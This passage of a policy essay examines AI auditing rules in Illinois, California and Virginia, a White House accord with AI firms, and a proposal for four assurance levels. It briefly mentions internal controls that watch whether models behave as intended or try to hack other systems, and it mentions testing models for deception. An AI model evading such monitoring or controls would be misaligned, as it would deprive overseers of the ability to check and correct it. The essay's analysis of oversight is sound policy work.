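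The Act limits this in two ways. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so critics can at least see when a threshold changes. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban is in the part of the Act that the auditor has to check. If a developer publicly describes a risk as low, an auditor could ask whether the evidence made that statement reasonable, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. An auditor could also read the duty narrowly and check only that the developer published the right documents on time. The first few audits will probably settle which reading becomes normal.

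### California's and Virginia's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

The first, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to establish the standards and procedures for IVOs. The rules on who qualifies and what IVOs test for are therefore still to come. They will depend heavily on who joins the working groups, because developers and auditors both have money at stake.

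The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Members of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. This gives California a way to punish a bad auditor, which Illinois lacks.

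AB 1405's ban on unregistered AI audits applies only to "covered" audits, although some accounts, including Transparency Coalition's, describe it as banning all of them. The version introduced in 2025 defined a covered audit as one that a state law required an independent third party to carry out. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said the bill neither required audits nor prescribed how to do them. It listed three other California bills that would have required audits, but they concerned discrimination and people's dealings with AI systems, not the dangers of frontier models. If the final definition is similar, the registry may not apply to audits under Illinois law, which in any case start a year earlier.

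AB 1405 became weaker on conflicts of interest as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids an auditor to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client only "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could ask for a job as soon as the audit ends. The law also bans any audit where a relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, but a hope of future employment is hard to prove.

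The 12-month rule would have been awkward in such a small field, where people change jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its frontier law, came out in November. By then Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had advised on it, had joined OpenAI. Ball had also helped to write Brundage's proposal for frontier audits. Neither move was improper, and neither man was auditing his new employer. But a three-month wait would still have been better than none, even if a year's wait would keep too many experts out of auditing.

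AB 1405 exempts accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them instead. This avoids duplicating the work of an existing regulator, but an accountancy board may not know how to judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge in an AI model.

Virginia's HB 797 required a legislative commission on technology to study licensing IVOs and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. A licence would be stronger than California's registry if it required auditors to prove their competence. Illinois developers will need auditors by the start of 2028, so Virginia would have to act quickly for any licensing scheme to influence the first round of audits.

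### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

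The companies agreed to four layers of control for frontier models:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from hacking into other systems
- An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them

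This is a sound arrangement, and roughly how a bank or other large company organises its financial controls. The board committee is especially useful, because an auditor who reports only to a project's managers can do little if they ignore her. But the accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

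The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then announced that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, the companies must announce how they will introduce technical controls. They must put minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

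A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would use. The board committee will aim to meet within a month of the hiring deadline, when even a brief assessment might not be finished. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving the report in 2028.

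The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai objected in November that it didn't define who was qualified, what independence required or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The accord also accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator doesn't have to judge whether a company's controls are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to keep the promise without changing anything, by naming organisations that already work inside them, such as METR.

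The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They know the technology, but they would choose both the auditors and the standards. None of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, includes publishing the auditor's findings.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Doing so could affect Illinois, whose Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own rules. The federal rules must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, and the state's emergency management agency decides whether they do. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would violate the Illinois Act. The accord couldn't qualify in its present form because it doesn't require anything, and no federal law yet requires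 such audits. Newsom called for national regulation in his September announcement.

### Four levels of assurance

Neither Illinois nor the accord specifies how certain an auditor must be. Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before any of these measures. It proposed specifying certainty with four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how deeply an auditor has investigated and therefore how much a reader can trust the conclusion. The costs below are the paper's rough guesses.

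| Level | Time and cost | A conclusion it could support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The model has abilities the tests missed, or staff don't follow the company's written rules |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, or a careful fraud |
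| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no secret training run above an agreed size | Someone has tampered with the monitoring, or several parties are colluding |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | A method of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor can query several versions of a model and read a few internal documents, but must take much of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues admit that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other professions. At AAL-2 the auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one the public is using. At AAL-3 the auditor can investigate anything that worries it, and it follows major decisions as the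 company makes them. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections, physical tests of computer chips for tampering, and rewards for whistleblowers. This level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The higher levels matter because an auditor can be right about one product and still mislead people about the company. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models at once, and its public chatbot could be well controlled while an internal version with more freedom and fewer safeguards was not. A finding can also go out of date if the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, so an annual report of the kind Illinois requires could be out of date within weeks. The proposal would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it, or lower its level, once they no longer held.

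Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected that auditors could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026 with some investment. With much more investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2. Donors fund the work, which meets one condition of AAL-3, but METR can't examine whatever it likes.

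The rules on conflicts of interest get stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard disclosures. At AAL-2, auditors must be accredited, have a range of clients, disclose their contract terms, and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the company under audit.

Some of these ideas also appear in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first for frontier evaluations. AEF-1 bans fees that depend on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. It also lets the evaluator choose the tests and measures, so a developer can't limit the work to confirming its own results. The companies that signed the accord could write AEF-1 into their contracts this month, and readers would then know much more about the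 terms of the work, although the companies would still choose their own auditors.

The proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit AI counterpart to the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, an overseer would read the unredacted reports and could inspect the audits. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be expected to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The table compares AAL-2 with the two measures that create demand for audits.

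| Question | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed | Companies closest to the state of the art |
| Who may do the audit? | A third party with "demonstrated competence" | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | An accredited organisation |
| Who sets the test? | Mostly the developer, in its framework | The companies, in joint meetings | Published criteria, with methods the auditor chooses |
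| What rules cover conflicts? | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result | None specified | Cooling-off periods, a spread of clients and public terms |
| Who sees the full report? | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The board, executives and sometimes regulators |

An Illinois developer could satisfy the law with an audit at either of the first two levels, or with a document review that doesn't fit the scale. The law gives it little financial reason to choose the better audit. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and the maximum fine for a first failure to have any audit is $1 million. A large company would probably not skip the audit, because the bad publicity could cost far more than the fine, but it might well buy a cheaper one, since few customers know the difference. Illinois could improve this without new technical requirements by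 making auditors state the level of assurance on the first page of their reports.

### Supporters, objectors and sellers

According to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and an industry trade group opposed it. OpenAI may sincerely want outside checks, but it also has commercial reasons to accept this law. It was already paying some of the costs of outside assessment, and the law makes its large competitors pay too. It can choose its auditor and will write most of the criteria for the audit. The expense is also small for a company of its size. A developer's support is therefore weak evidence that an audit law is strict, though it doesn't show that the law is useless.

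Developers could also use a favorable audit report to deflect scrutiny. The law firm Cooley, which advises technology companies, lists a lower risk of regulatory inquiries among the benefits of an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. An audit would do this if the attorney general treated a clean report on a lenient framework as proof of safety, because the company would then be harder to challenge.

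Cooley also warns that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and it advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. Cathy O'Neil's clients had the same worry about audits of hiring software, and many decided not to have one. Large frontier developers won't have that choice after 2027, but Levi and colleagues suggest they consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which would let them find out the result in advance. A trial could do good if the company fixes the problems it finds, but the public would see only the second audit and might never learn what the first had found or how long the problems had existed.

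The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, raised a more serious objection in 2025, when it told California's legislature that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources to do the work. The Assembly committee replied that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York's bias-audit law, and named Holistic AI and BABL AI among them. New York's experience is a poor answer to the complaint about standards, since many of the audits there broke the city's rules. Firms that calculate selection rates for hiring software also may not be able to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

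The committee also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI. KPMG sells audits, and endorsing them in the survey did not commit respondents to paying for one.

The Alliance is largely right about standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI. This is a better reason to start with modest audits and describe them honestly than to wait, because auditors seldom invest in methods and staff for work that no client has to buy. The first audit obligations in Illinois begin almost 18 months after the law's signing, and auditors, developers and the state could use that time to agree on at least a basic set of tests. AB 1405 partly addresses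 the Alliance's second complaint by setting rules for auditors' conduct, but California doesn't have to open its registry until a year after Illinois's audits begin.

Some of the people calling for accreditation would profit from it. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company sells accredited assessments, as *Fortune* disclosed above her article. The evaluators who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* could also gain from a rule that required developers to use approved suppliers. So could the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two of whose people co-wrote the paper.

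Their argument doesn't depend on their motives. An accreditor can check an auditor's competence before the first report, while a customer may discover a bad auditor only after something goes wrong. But most existing accreditation covers management systems, such as those in ISO/IEC 42001, and ordinary business uses of AI agents, so if the White House companies had to hire an accredited auditor by 31 December, accounting firms and certifiers would probably have an advantage over the small groups that know how to test a model for deception. Desai herself writes that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each have skills the other lacks. A joint audit would be the obvious solution, and Brundage and colleagues suggest one, with a single lead auditor responsible for the whole report.
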